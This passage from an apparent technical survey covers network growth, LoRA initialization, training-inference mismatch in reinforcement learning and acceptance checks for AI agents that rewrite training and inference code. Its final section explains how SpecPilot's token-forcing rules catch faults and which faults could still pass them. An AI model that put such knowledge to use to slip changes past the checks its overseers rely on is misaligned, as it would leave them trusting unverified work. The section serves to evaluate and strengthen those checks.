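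Net2Net would widen this network by using two copies of the unit, each with an outgoing weight v of 0.5. The output is still 1, and so is the gradient for each v, so each v falls to 0.4. The gradient for each w is 0.5, because it is proportional to v, so each w falls to 0.95. The new output is 2 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The functions were equal, but the gradients were not. The two outgoing weights together fell by 0.2, twice as much as the single weight in the original, while each incoming weight fell by half as much. Other networks that start with the same function give other results:

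| Network | Output at the start | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 1 | 0.81 |
| Two copies, with v halved | 1 | 0.76 |
| Original unit plus a new one with w = 1 and v = 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Original unit plus a new one with w = 0 and v = 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Two copies, with w and v both divided by √2 | 1 | 0.81 |

In the fourth network, the new unit can never learn. The gradient for v is zero because the unit's value is zero, and the gradient for w is zero because v is zero. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) similarly warns that layers whose weights all start at zero preserve the function but can't train.

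The result also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which is common for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate. The original network would still go to 0.81, but the two copies with v halved would go to 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In Lok's enlarged model, the first gradient reaches only the 36 new gates. The blocks behind those gates, which hold nearly all of the roughly 604 million added parameters, get no gradient until the gates move away from zero. If a block instead has an open gate and output weights of zero, the first gradient reaches those output weights.

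### Copies that stay identical

The two copies in the example also stay equal throughout training. If w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂, both copies get the same gradients, so they are still equal after the update, and the same argument applies to every later step, whatever the data. It also holds for Adam if the copies start with the same optimizer state. The network therefore always computes 2v · relu(w · x), which a single unit with an outgoing weight of 2v could compute. In the last row of the table, the widened network also matches the original at every later step in exact arithmetic.

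Dropout breaks this symmetry by randomly switching off units during training, which gives the copies different gradients. When training has no such randomness, Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the copied weights, although the larger network then only approximates the original function.

Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly breaks the symmetry without changing the function. With outgoing weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the output is still 1, but one step moves the incoming weights to about 0.967 and 0.933. *SPARKLING* (2026) compares its method of widening networks against uneven splitting, noise that cancels between the copies, and no intervention. With its method, the loss rises briefly and then recovers quickly, which *SPARKLING* interprets as a sign that the new units are becoming different from the old ones.

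### Adapters that start at zero

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes a trained weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so a layer with input z computes

(W + BA)z

LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument here. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter's rank r is 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Fine-tuning then trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

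By default, A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA = 0 and the model behaves exactly as it did before. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for the adapter are

∂L/∂B = g(Az)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = Bᵀgzᵀ.

When B = 0, the gradient with respect to A is zero, so the first step changes only B. From the second step on, B is usually nonzero, so A changes too. If A and B both started at zero, neither would ever change.

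Starting with A at zero and B random also gives BA = 0, so the choice might seem arbitrary. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, show that it affects training. Their theory covers one adapter, one training example and an Adam-like optimizer, in a layer whose width n is very large. Each value in Az is a sum of n terms, so changing every weight in A by η can change that value by about ηn. What happens next depends on B:

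- If B starts at zero, its entries are only about η in size after a few steps. The adapter's output is then about η × ηn = η²n, which stays bounded for learning rates up to about 1/√n.
- If B starts with random values, its entries are already about 1 in size. The output is about ηn, so the learning rate can't exceed about 1/n. At that rate, B barely changes from its random starting values.

For n = 4,096, the limits are 1/64 and 1/4,096, ignoring constants. A drawback of starting B at zero is that the intermediate values Az can become large in wide layers.

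Experiments partly confirm the theory. Hayou and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When B started at zero, the best accuracy was 90.69%, at a learning rate of 0.00008. When A started at zero, it was 89.47%, at 0.00001. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the best learning rate was the same for both initializations, and starting B at zero gave only slightly higher accuracy.

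Neither matrix has to start at zero. In *Beyond Zero Initialization*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave both matrices random values and subtracted their initial product from W, so the model still computed the same function at the start. On language-understanding tasks with T5-Base, this improved accuracy by up to 10% at small learning rates and by about 1% near the best rate. Their theoretical explanation is that when B starts at zero, a learning rate that is too small weakens the adapter twice, by slowing both the growth of B and the effect of training A.

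The researchers then left out the subtraction, so that fine-tuning started from a slightly altered model. Final accuracy was indistinguishable unless the initial values were around eight times the usual size or more, when it fell sharply. Without the subtraction, many adapters can share one unmodified base model. In these tests, how the initial function was divided between A and B mattered more than whether fine-tuning started from exactly the original function.

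### Preserving how the network trains

*Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) defines two requirements for a method of enlarging a network. The method is *loss-preserving* if the loss is the same just before and just after growth. The stronger requirement is that it be *training-dynamics-preserving*, which means that after growth the loss falls as fast per unit of compute as it would in a model of the larger size trained from scratch to the same loss.

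A method preserves the function if the enlarged network computes the same function as the small one it came from, and it preserves the training dynamics if the enlarged network trains like another large network. According to Shen and colleagues, engineers can confirm from a method's implementation that it preserves the function, but only an experiment can show that it preserves the training dynamics.

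To get the second property, a growth method has to adjust the optimizer state and learning rate as well as the weights. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. In the one-unit example, copying the unit halves the gradient for each w, so the first average should be halved and the second divided by four. The learning rate should match the rate the large reference model was using when it had the same loss.

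Shen and colleagues tested these conditions on GPT-2 models. Resetting the optimizer's averages to zero left the loss correct right after growth but made training very unstable. Restarting the learning-rate schedule also made training unstable. When they handled both properly, the enlarged model's loss curve followed that of the large model.

Growth saved less compute the longer the models trained. For a 768-million-parameter model that doubled its depth twice, the saving was 30% compared with a baseline trained for 5,000 steps, 14.5% for 10,000 steps and 10.4% for 14,000.

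A matching loss right after growth is therefore a useful check for gross mistakes, but it establishes little else. If someone copied the unit in the example and forgot to halve v, the output would be 2 instead of 1, and the loss would jump from 0.5 to 2. But an output of −1 would give the same loss as the correct output of 1, so equal losses don't establish that the functions are equal. Comparing logits with dropout switched off is a better test of whether they are.

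None of these checks would detect copies that stay identical, a new part that can't learn, or a reset optimizer. All five networks in the table start with the same loss. To find these problems, a team has to inspect the gradients and run at least a few updates. To support a claim about training dynamics, it also needs the loss curve of a comparable large model.

### Does an equal start give a better final model?

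Starting a grown network equal to the original clearly prevents a sudden loss of accuracy, but there is little evidence that it makes the final model better. In the most direct test, Yao and colleagues grew BERT-large with and without masks. Both versions started the new weights at random values, so only the masked version preserved the original network's function. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

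| Method | Gradual growth | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|
| With masks | 83.2 | 79.1 |
| Without masks | 82.2 | 77.9 |

The masked version scored about a point higher on both schedules. But the masks also introduced the new weights gradually, which may itself have helped. The version without masks still matched a model trained from scratch, which scored 82.2 and took more than twice as long to train. It also matched another growth method, which is meant to preserve the function by copying weights and scored 82.1.

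*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* compares two ways of adding copied layers. Plain copies change the function and cause a spike in the loss. Starting the last sub-layer of each copy at zero preserves the function and avoids the spike, but both methods converge equally fast.

Some researchers consider equality at initialization essential. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. The developers initialized it to compute the same function as the earlier, smaller model, even though this made the experts similar to one another. They argue that the experts can become different later, but that no later stage can recover a lost function. Their evidence is thin, because they never saved the output of the comparison behind this choice, and the loss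 figures are recorded only in a session transcript. Models in other studies recovered from loss spikes, which also counts against the claim, at least for smaller models.

*Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more favorable result for four small image classifiers. Networks grown from smaller ones reached about the same training loss as networks of the same size trained from scratch, and their test loss was 0.024 to 0.046 lower. This suggests that starting out equal to a smaller network doesn't make the final network worse. The comparison can't show that this equality caused the improvement, because it didn't include networks that were grown without being equal at initialization.

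Equality at initialization can't help a team choose between methods that all preserve the function. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of an 8-million-parameter language model in several ways. One method copied every unit. Another kept the old network in one part of the new one and left the rest inactive at first. Both preserved the original function. Copying gave the lower average loss in every 16-step test and in 128-step tests with dropout and shuffled data, but the other method did better in all three 128-step tests without dropout or shuffling.

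This pattern fits the symmetry argument, since identical copies stay identical when training has no randomness, but dropout can make them diverge. The evidence comes only from short runs of one very small model. Unlu also changed dropout and data order together, so the tests can't separate their effects.

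## What each standard guarantees after further training

Training runs a changed component thousands of times, and each update starts from the weights the last one produced. A difference too small to matter in one forward pass can therefore grow, fade or stay the same size. Equality at initialization guarantees nothing after further training, since a widened network can diverge from the original at the first update. The other standards guarantee more, but only under conditions that a single-step test doesn't check.

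### Identical steps give identical weights

Let Sₜ be the complete state of a training run before step t, including the weights, the optimizer's averages and the state of the random number generator. One step computes

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Dₜ)

where Dₜ is the data for that step. Let F′ be the changed program. If both runs start from the same S₀ and both programs return the same bits for S₀ and D₀, then S₁ is the same in both runs. The programs therefore receive identical inputs at the next step, so S₂ is the same too. By induction, the final weights are identical.

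In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated a reinforcement learning run with the same seed, data and execution settings, and all five repeats matched bit for bit.

The argument holds only if every step matches, including the backward pass and the optimizer's arithmetic. A test at the starting weights covers only the first step, and later steps can involve inputs that the test didn't include, as happened at ByteDance.

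Matching forward passes also don't guarantee identical weights after further training. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes Unimatch, a system in which the training and inference engines give every token exactly the same probability. Its attention gradients still depend on how the trainer divides long texts among GPUs, so two runs that divide them differently can end with different weights, even though the engines match within each run.

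If two programs compute the same function of both the inputs and the weights in exact arithmetic, the same induction shows that they would stay equal throughout training without rounding. On a real machine, each training step adds a rounding difference, so how close the programs stay depends on how much these differences grow.

### How far a small error can grow

Let dₜ be the distance between the weights of the two runs. Suppose the changed program adds an error of at most e at each step, and one step of training multiplies an existing difference by at most L. Then

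dₜ₊₁ ≤ L · dₜ + e

Starting from d₀ = 0, the bound is e after one step, Le + e after two and L²e + Le + e after three. After n steps it is

dₙ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

or ne if L is exactly 1.

| L | Largest possible difference after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 100e |
| 1 | 1,000e |
| 1.01 | about 2.1 million e |

L depends on the curvature of the loss. For a single weight w with loss aw²/2, a gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηa)w, so it multiplies the difference between two values of w by L = |1 − ηa| in size. With η = 0.1, differences shrink by 1% per step if a = 0.1 and grow by 1% if a = −0.1, where the loss curves downward.

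The 2.1 million figure is an upper bound. A difference reaches it only if every error points in the direction that training stretches most, and training stretches that direction by the full 1% every time. In practice, some errors cancel and some directions shrink. Still, a tolerance on one step can guarantee little, because an error of 2⁻²⁴, the unit roundoff of FP32, could grow to about 0.12.

Also, a kernel test compares outputs, whereas e in this formula is an error in the weight update. Adam's first step has about the same size for any nonzero gradient, so a small gradient error that changes the sign can cause a much larger update error. If a gradient is 10⁻⁶ in one run and −10⁻⁶ in the other, and the learning rate is 0.001, the weights end up about 0.002 apart, which is a thousand times the difference between the gradients.

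### One changed bit in ordinary training

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight by a single bit. After three passes through the data, the two runs had accuracies of 41.3% and 30.9%, but by the end of training they had 90.0% and 90.12%.

The researchers then trained 100 models for each of several sources of variation. When only the GPU library's nondeterminism varied, two models disagreed on 10.5% of test images on average. When all the sources varied, including the initial weights and the order of the data, they disagreed on 10.7%. In one test, the library's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%. Changing one bit of one weight produced roughly as much variation in performance as any of these sources.

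For linear models, by contrast, a run with a one-bit change stayed close to the original throughout training. This fits the bound above, because the loss of these models never curves downward.

How long networks stay this sensitive is less clear. Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation in accuracy when they introduced nondeterminism only after 50 of the 500 passes through the data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) report in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny perturbations reliably separate runs early in training but the effect fades rapidly. These results don't directly conflict, because Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues judged separation by the distance between the weights, the loss along a path between the two networks and the similarity of their internal values, rather than by variation in accuracy.

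These experiments show that rounding leads to a different model, but they don't show that the model is worse. A change makes models worse if it lowers their expected quality over many runs. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found almost no such loss in overall accuracy. They trained a standard classifier on ImageNet several times each with only hardware and software noise and with only deliberate randomness, such as shuffled data. The average accuracies were 76.60% and 76.61%, respectively.

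Results for small groups varied much more. In a set of face photographs, noise disproportionately affected accuracy for older people and men, two groups with few examples of the attribute that the model was learning to recognize. Removing the noise added an overhead of up to 746% on some hardware.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) offers an explanation for the stable averages. If a group of trained networks is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, its members' accuracy must vary somewhat on any finite test set but can still be nearly the same on the full range of possible inputs. The language model BERT-Large was an exception, as its runs did differ in quality.

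### The same distribution of trained models

Distributional equality carries over to training as equality between the distributions over final models, though individual runs can still differ. This holds if the two samplers draw every text with the same probability from any given state, and if each update depends only on the current state, the sampled text, and random choices that are independent of the sampling method. Each possible next state then has the same probability under both samplers and, by induction, so does each possible final model.

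If the distributions of a whole batch differ by at most δ in total variation distance at each step, the distributions over models differ by at most nδ after n steps, so the bound grows linearly. The bound is useful only when δ is very small. With the BF16 rounding in Kaplan's experiment, it would reach 1, the maximum possible distance, within one response of ordinary length.

Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, used speculative decoding to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Speculative decoding cut generation time per step from 100 seconds to 57. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest rose from about 3% to about 33% both with and without it, and the two accuracy curves overlapped closely. *Beat the long tail* (2025) also reports matching reward curves, with over 30% less generation time.

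Iso and colleagues conclude that the method "preserves the optimization trajectory". The theorem supports the weaker claim that it preserves the distribution over trajectories. The curves are consistent with that weaker claim but can't confirm it.

The guarantee also depends on the rest of the pipeline. Iso and colleagues note that the loss must use the target model's probabilities, not the draft model's. They also keep the draft model's own training from sending gradients into the model that they want to improve. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list other ways to break it:

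- The engine restricts sampling to likely tokens but reports the unrestricted probabilities.
- The pipeline turns tokens into text and back, which can produce a different sequence of tokens.
- The pipeline filters responses by reward, or postpones long ones, so the outcome affects which responses enter a batch.

In asynchronous training, the engine keeps generating responses while the trainer updates the weights, so a change in generation speed can change the training data even if the sampler draws every response with the right probability. For example, speculative decoding speeds up predictable text more than surprising text. If the trainer takes the first 64 responses to finish, predictable responses become more likely to enter the batch. Faster generation can also change how many updates the weights used for each response lag behind the trainer's. Iso and colleagues tested one asynchronous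 setup, in which the sampler was one update behind, and found similar learning curves. Longer delays could give different results.

### How a mismatch biases the update

A small example shows how even a slight mismatch between the inference engine and the training engine can bias an update.

Suppose a response is a single token, A or B, and the trainer gives each a probability of 50%. Because of rounding, the inference engine gives A 51%. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so training has no reason to prefer either. Let z be A's logit minus B's. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With samples from the trainer's own distribution, the average update is

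0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

With samples from the inference engine, it is

0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01

which pushes the model toward A. If both answers earned −1 instead, the push would be away from A. Li, Zhou and Lan call this part of the update the drift. Since the trainer copies its new weights back to the inference engine, the drift can accumulate.

### VeXact and the effect of removing the mismatch

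*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine built to measure this effect. VeXact shares model code and kernels with the training engine and uses batch-invariant kernels, so both engines compute bitwise identical log-probabilities for each sampled token.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. One run generated text with VeXact and the other with ordinary vLLM, and in both runs the two engines used the same weights. Both runs used REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. It uses each batch for only one update, so old samples can't explain a failure. The vLLM run improved at first but began to collapse after step 280.

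| Reward | vLLM before the collapse | vLLM after the collapse | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 problems | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

They also tested GRPO, a common algorithm that can make several updates from one batch, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and limits how far this ratio can move an update. The old probability can come from either engine. VeXact kept the training reward near 0.93. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With the probabilities recorded by vLLM, it fell to about 0.4.

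Recomputing the probabilities in the trainer hides the mismatch, because the ratio no longer involves vLLM, which drew the sample. The usual measures of how far the model had moved looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. Using vLLM's probabilities corrects the ratio, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the model. Some of that improvement may exist only in the trainer's arithmetic and disappear when vLLM generates the next batch.

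To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether each update moved the probabilities of its own training tokens in the intended direction. Over the first 10 steps of a run on school mathematics, 17.3% of the tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because tokens share weights, so even an exact update for one token can push another's probability the wrong way. The result may depend on this small setup.

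VeXact also stayed more stable with other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model, though all the tests were on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues later repeated the 30-billion-parameter experiment with Unimatch in place of VeXact. With the ordinary engines, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while with Unimatch it reached 36.7%. They used nearly the same recipe and one run per method, so the result confirms the collapse but is weak evidence about other settings.

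Short tests can miss this kind of failure. For the first 120 steps, the ordinary run and the Unimatch run had almost the same scores. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes another system that matches the two engines, and reports that matching them brought no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. But the paper also cites a run of the model GLM-5.2 by the company Fireworks in which the reward collapsed early, around step 20, while a run with bitwise-matched engines remained stable.

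### Why nearly matching engines can still fail

Zhu and colleagues found that, for tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the typical mismatch was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one optimizer step. The ratio that GRPO uses to measure learning can therefore consist largely of rounding differences.

In a system that otherwise had no mismatch, they also changed one number in the first layer's input for one token by one rounding unit. The log-probabilities of later tokens differed by 69% to 91% as much as they do between the ordinary engines. Restoring one of the ordinary methods for combining results across GPUs brought back more than 90% of the mismatch on the tokens it affected. For this model, fixing most of the causes of the mismatch therefore reduced it very little. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a tiny difference can send a token to a different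 expert.

### Correcting the update

A pipeline can also keep the mismatch and correct for it with importance sampling, which multiplies each sample's update by the trainer's probability for that sample divided by the inference engine's. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.5/0.51 for A and 0.5/0.49 for B, and the average update is exactly zero again.

The exact weight for a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. For a 1,000-token response, the weight would be about 21,000 if every ratio were 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every ratio were 0.99. A few responses could then dominate the update. Most systems therefore weight each token separately and cap the ratio, often at 2, which brings back some bias.

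Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that using exact token weights can make the gradient's error bound more than 20 times as large as with no correction. They propose a cap that is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, because a given difference in logits barely changes the ratio for those tokens. Their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

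The VeXact researchers came close to the exact baseline on their 1.7-billion-parameter model by combining corrections that cap the ratio for each token and reject any response whose total mismatch is too large. This is the best argument against the view that training needs bitwise identity. However, the method discards some responses, and the researchers consider the choice of thresholds largely ad hoc without an exact run for comparison.

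Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger model. Capping token weights delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. Applying four corrections together from step 200 prevented it, and the model scored 35.8% on AIME 2024, close to Unimatch's 36.7%. More than a quarter of the mismatch remained, so a run can succeed without an exact match, at least for 100 steps. The corrections made each step take 35% to 47% longer.

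The best correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the difference due to rounding and number formats, which stays roughly constant during training, from the difference due to out-of-date weights, which grows with each update. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that out-of-date weights cause a mismatch even when both engines use the same batch-invariant kernels. Their correction, score centering, subtracts the average derivative under the sampler. In the two-token example, this average is 0.01, and subtracting it removes the drift.

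Li, Zhou and Lan trained a 600-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps and measured how far each resulting model was from one trained without mismatch. They divided this distance by the average distance between two models trained independently without mismatch, so a value near 1 means that the resulting model was about as far away as a rerun without mismatch would be.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler: distance | 8-bit sampler: accuracy | Out-of-date sampler: distance | Out-of-date sampler: accuracy |
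|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Capped importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.50 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.10 | 32.0% |

Training without mismatch reached 46.5%. Either correction was enough for the 8-bit sampler, which rounds more coarsely than the trainer, but neither fully corrected for a sampler that kept its original weights throughout.

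Corrections also leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training still improves the model as the training engine computes it, but users receive the model as the inference engine computes it. *Sampler Replay* (2026) argues that training should improve the sampler instead.

### Reducing or removing the mismatch

Qi and colleagues reduce the mismatch by switching both engines from BF16 to FP16, which rounds eight times more finely. BF16 became popular because its wide range keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. FP16 needs loss scaling to prevent this, which means multiplying the loss by a large number before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues argue that the wide range matters less in reinforcement learning because earlier training has already settled the typical size of the values.

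FP16 gave more stable training and higher rewards across several algorithms and model families and in two software frameworks. The benefit seems to come from closer agreement between the engines, because FP16 didn't make the original model more accurate. Before any reinforcement learning, a model scored 20.1% on one set of contest problems in FP16 and 22.6% in BF16. Qi and colleagues write that FP16 "virtually" eliminates the mismatch, while Marek and Ryabinin say that FP16 greatly reduces but doesn't entirely remove it.

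Other teams have made the two engines match exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a run that used the same forward kernels in vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan. Over 100 training steps on school mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster and reached a higher reward than when the two engines used different kernels.

IsoExec uses a written contract between the engines. For each part of the model, the contract names the kernel and every setting that can affect rounding, such as the number format of a running total. Each engine computes a short fingerprint of the contract, and the system compares the fingerprints. IsoExec also does not run with a number of GPUs unless someone has shown that the results stay the same with that number.

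Unimatch lets each engine divide the work in its own way. Where possible, each GPU computes complete outputs, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, the system converts partial results to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same total in any order. In the 300-step run, the engines' results matched for all 16.6 billion generated tokens.

| System | Model | Time per step, compared with ordinary engines |
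|---|---|---|
| vLLM and TorchTitan | Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4 times |
| VeXact, as Zhu and colleagues measured it | Two models of 30 and 35 billion parameters | 7.3 to 10.9 times |
| IsoExec | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.25 times |
| Unimatch | Two models of 30 and 35 billion parameters | 0.98 to 1.04 times |

The baselines differ, but the last row suggests that an exact match no longer has to slow training much. It still takes a lot of engineering. Unimatch has about 43,000 lines of code and needs a new kernel for each new operation that adds partial results. It also uses more memory than the ordinary engines.

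### Distillation tolerates more

The acceptable amount of mismatch also depends on what the model is learning from. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates responses, and each token's score is a fixed teacher model's log-probability for that token minus the student's.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter student with increasingly inaccurate samplers. They counted a run as a failure if the student ended at least 20% further from the teacher than one trained with an ordinary engine and the difference was statistically significant. Distillation passed with over 200 times the ordinary mismatch and failed at about twice that. In reinforcement learning with the same model, REINFORCE broke down at about 12 times the ordinary mismatch and GRPO at about 60 times.

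In the two-token example, if the student already matches the teacher, every token has a score of zero, so the update is zero whichever tokens the sampler picks most often. With a constant reward of 1, the same sampler keeps pushing the model toward A. An inaccurate sampler can slow the student's progress or move it in the wrong direction, but it doesn't change the target.

This protection is limited. As the student approached the teacher, the error from the mismatch shrank more slowly than the useful part of the update. In one test, the ratio of the error to the size of the update rose from 0.93 to 1.88.

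The limit also varies between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter student ended up more than five times as far from its teacher as it did with an ordinary engine when its mismatch was near the level at which the 7-billion-parameter student failed. Its mismatch came from 8-bit arithmetic, while the larger student's came from random noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Still, a team can't safely reuse a limit measured on another model.

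Corrections for individual tokens didn't help distillation. They adjust how much the student learns from each token but can't change which partial responses the sampler reaches. When Yu and colleagues raised the noise from a passing level to a failing one, the error from reaching different partial responses grew 5.3 times, while the error these corrections can address grew 2.1 times.

### A different model or a worse one

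A rounding change can make a training run collapse, but it can also alter a model's behavior without affecting its score. Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to combine four numbers into a target value. They rewarded correct answers and also measured how often the model labeled failed attempts as failures, which did not affect the reward.

In one experiment, the seed, the data and the total batch size stayed fixed, and only the way the trainer split each batch into smaller pieces changed. In exact arithmetic, the split does not affect the gradient. Across six ways of splitting the batch, the share of problems solved ranged from 33% to 46%, and the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

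None of the six splits is more correct than the others. Twenty runs with different random seeds had a similar spread, from 26% to 90%, so the rounding differences seem to have had about the same effect as new seeds. A team that changes a kernel and trains one new model therefore can't attribute a drop in honesty to the kernel, or take an unchanged score as evidence that the model is as honest as before. The team needs several runs with each kernel and a direct measurement of the behavior.

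The instability also appeared when the researchers trained models on examples that sometimes began with "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when to use the phrase. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behavior on failed answers also made admissions of failure more consistent, although the 1.5-billion-parameter models then solved fewer problems.

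## What the acceptance checks of automated optimizers establish

AI agents now rewrite parts of the AI pipeline with little supervision, and an automatic check determines which of their changes are kept. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that speed up speculative decoding. Over 164 hours, the agents made 486 code changes, of which the system kept 54. People can't read code closely at that pace, so in practice "preserves behavior" means passing the check.

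*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes BIEvolve, a filter for agents that write GPU kernels, which rejects kernels that lack batch invariance. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has agents split a large module into smaller kernels so that the system can check each one separately. Two other systems speed up training. At Amazon, *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to tune the settings of training jobs, while *A-Train* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change the learning algorithm as well as the code.

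| System | What the check compares | Relation it requires | Inputs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecPilot | Each output token with the original engine's top token | Mismatches about as rare as the original engine's own | Unseen prompts, with outputs of up to 4,096 tokens | GPU type, models and engine version |
| BIEvolve | One input's result, alone and in larger batches | Same bits | One input in a short list of batches | Hardware and software |
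| MKEvolve | Outputs of each kernel and of the whole module | Within a tolerance of 0.0001 | Five random inputs of one shape | GPU type and number format |
| ATTUNE | Settings, and the loss at the first training step | No setting known to alter training, and a loss within 5% | The first batch | Model, data, batch size and number format |
| A-Train | Quality of the trained model | No worse than the reference by more than a set amount | Hidden data | Model and hardware, in most searches |

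None of the five checks requires a new version to return the same bits as the old one. Only BIEvolve compares bits, and it compares a kernel's output with other output from the same kernel.

### How SpecPilot tests "lossless"

SpecPilot uses greedy decoding. Li and colleagues call a system lossless if a pass through the target model with its exact weights ranks every accepted token first. The output is then the target model's greedy text, except where rounding decides a near-tie. Their reference is the released speculative decoding engine. Its text already diverges from ordinary decoding, but wherever two texts first diverged, the more likely token was at most about 1.26 times as likely as the other (a difference of 0.232 in log-probability).

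A test for identical text would therefore reject lossless systems, and a test of task accuracy can miss faulty ones. The researchers instead use token forcing. The new system generates a text, and the stock engine is then run on that text to find its own top token at every position. A generated token is a mismatch if it differs from the top token, and its margin is the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. Both tokens follow the same prefix, so one mismatch doesn't cause others.

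The stock engine's own output has mismatches at 0.72% of tokens, nearly all of them near-ties. Token forcing rejects a new system under either of two rules:

- *Rate rule.* The system's mismatch rate exceeds the stock engine's by more than 0.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence.
- *Event rule.* Unexplained mismatches with a large margin are more frequent than in the stock engine's output, according to a statistical test.

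The system sets the near-tie threshold by taking the largest margin at which the stock engine first departed from ordinary decoding and rounding it up to a multiple of 1/8. A margin counts as large if it is more than twice this threshold. A margin of 0.232 gives a threshold of 0.25, so large margins are those above 0.5, where the top token was more than 1.65 times as likely as the chosen one. An audit excuses a large-margin mismatch if the stock engine reproduces it, or if the stock engine's top token changes with the amount of text it processes in one pass.

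The two rules catch different faults. A fault that changed one token in 1,000 would raise the mismatch rate only from 0.72% to about 0.82%, so the rate rule would accept it. The event rule could catch it if the margins were large. Some faults could pass both rules. For example, neither rule would reject a program that favored a particular word whenever it was nearly tied for first place, if this affected fewer than one token in 200.

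To test the method, the researchers deliberately broke two systems by adding 2 to the logit of every seventh vocabulary token once an output passed 2,048 tokens. This makes each of those tokens about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. The outputs shown to agents during development stop at 2,048 tokens, so the fault appeared only in the final test, where outputs could be twice as long.

Accuracy didn't reveal the fault. On the 27-billion-parameter model, it changed by −0.3 points for the lossless system (95% interval −1.6 to 0.7) and by −1.6 points for the faulty one (−3.6 to 0.3). Token forcing clearly separated the lossless systems from the faulty ones. The two lossless systems had almost the same mismatch rates as the stock engine, while the faulty ones had rates of 2.0% and 2.4%. The audit examined 200 large-margin mismatches in each faulty system and could explain fewer than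 ten.

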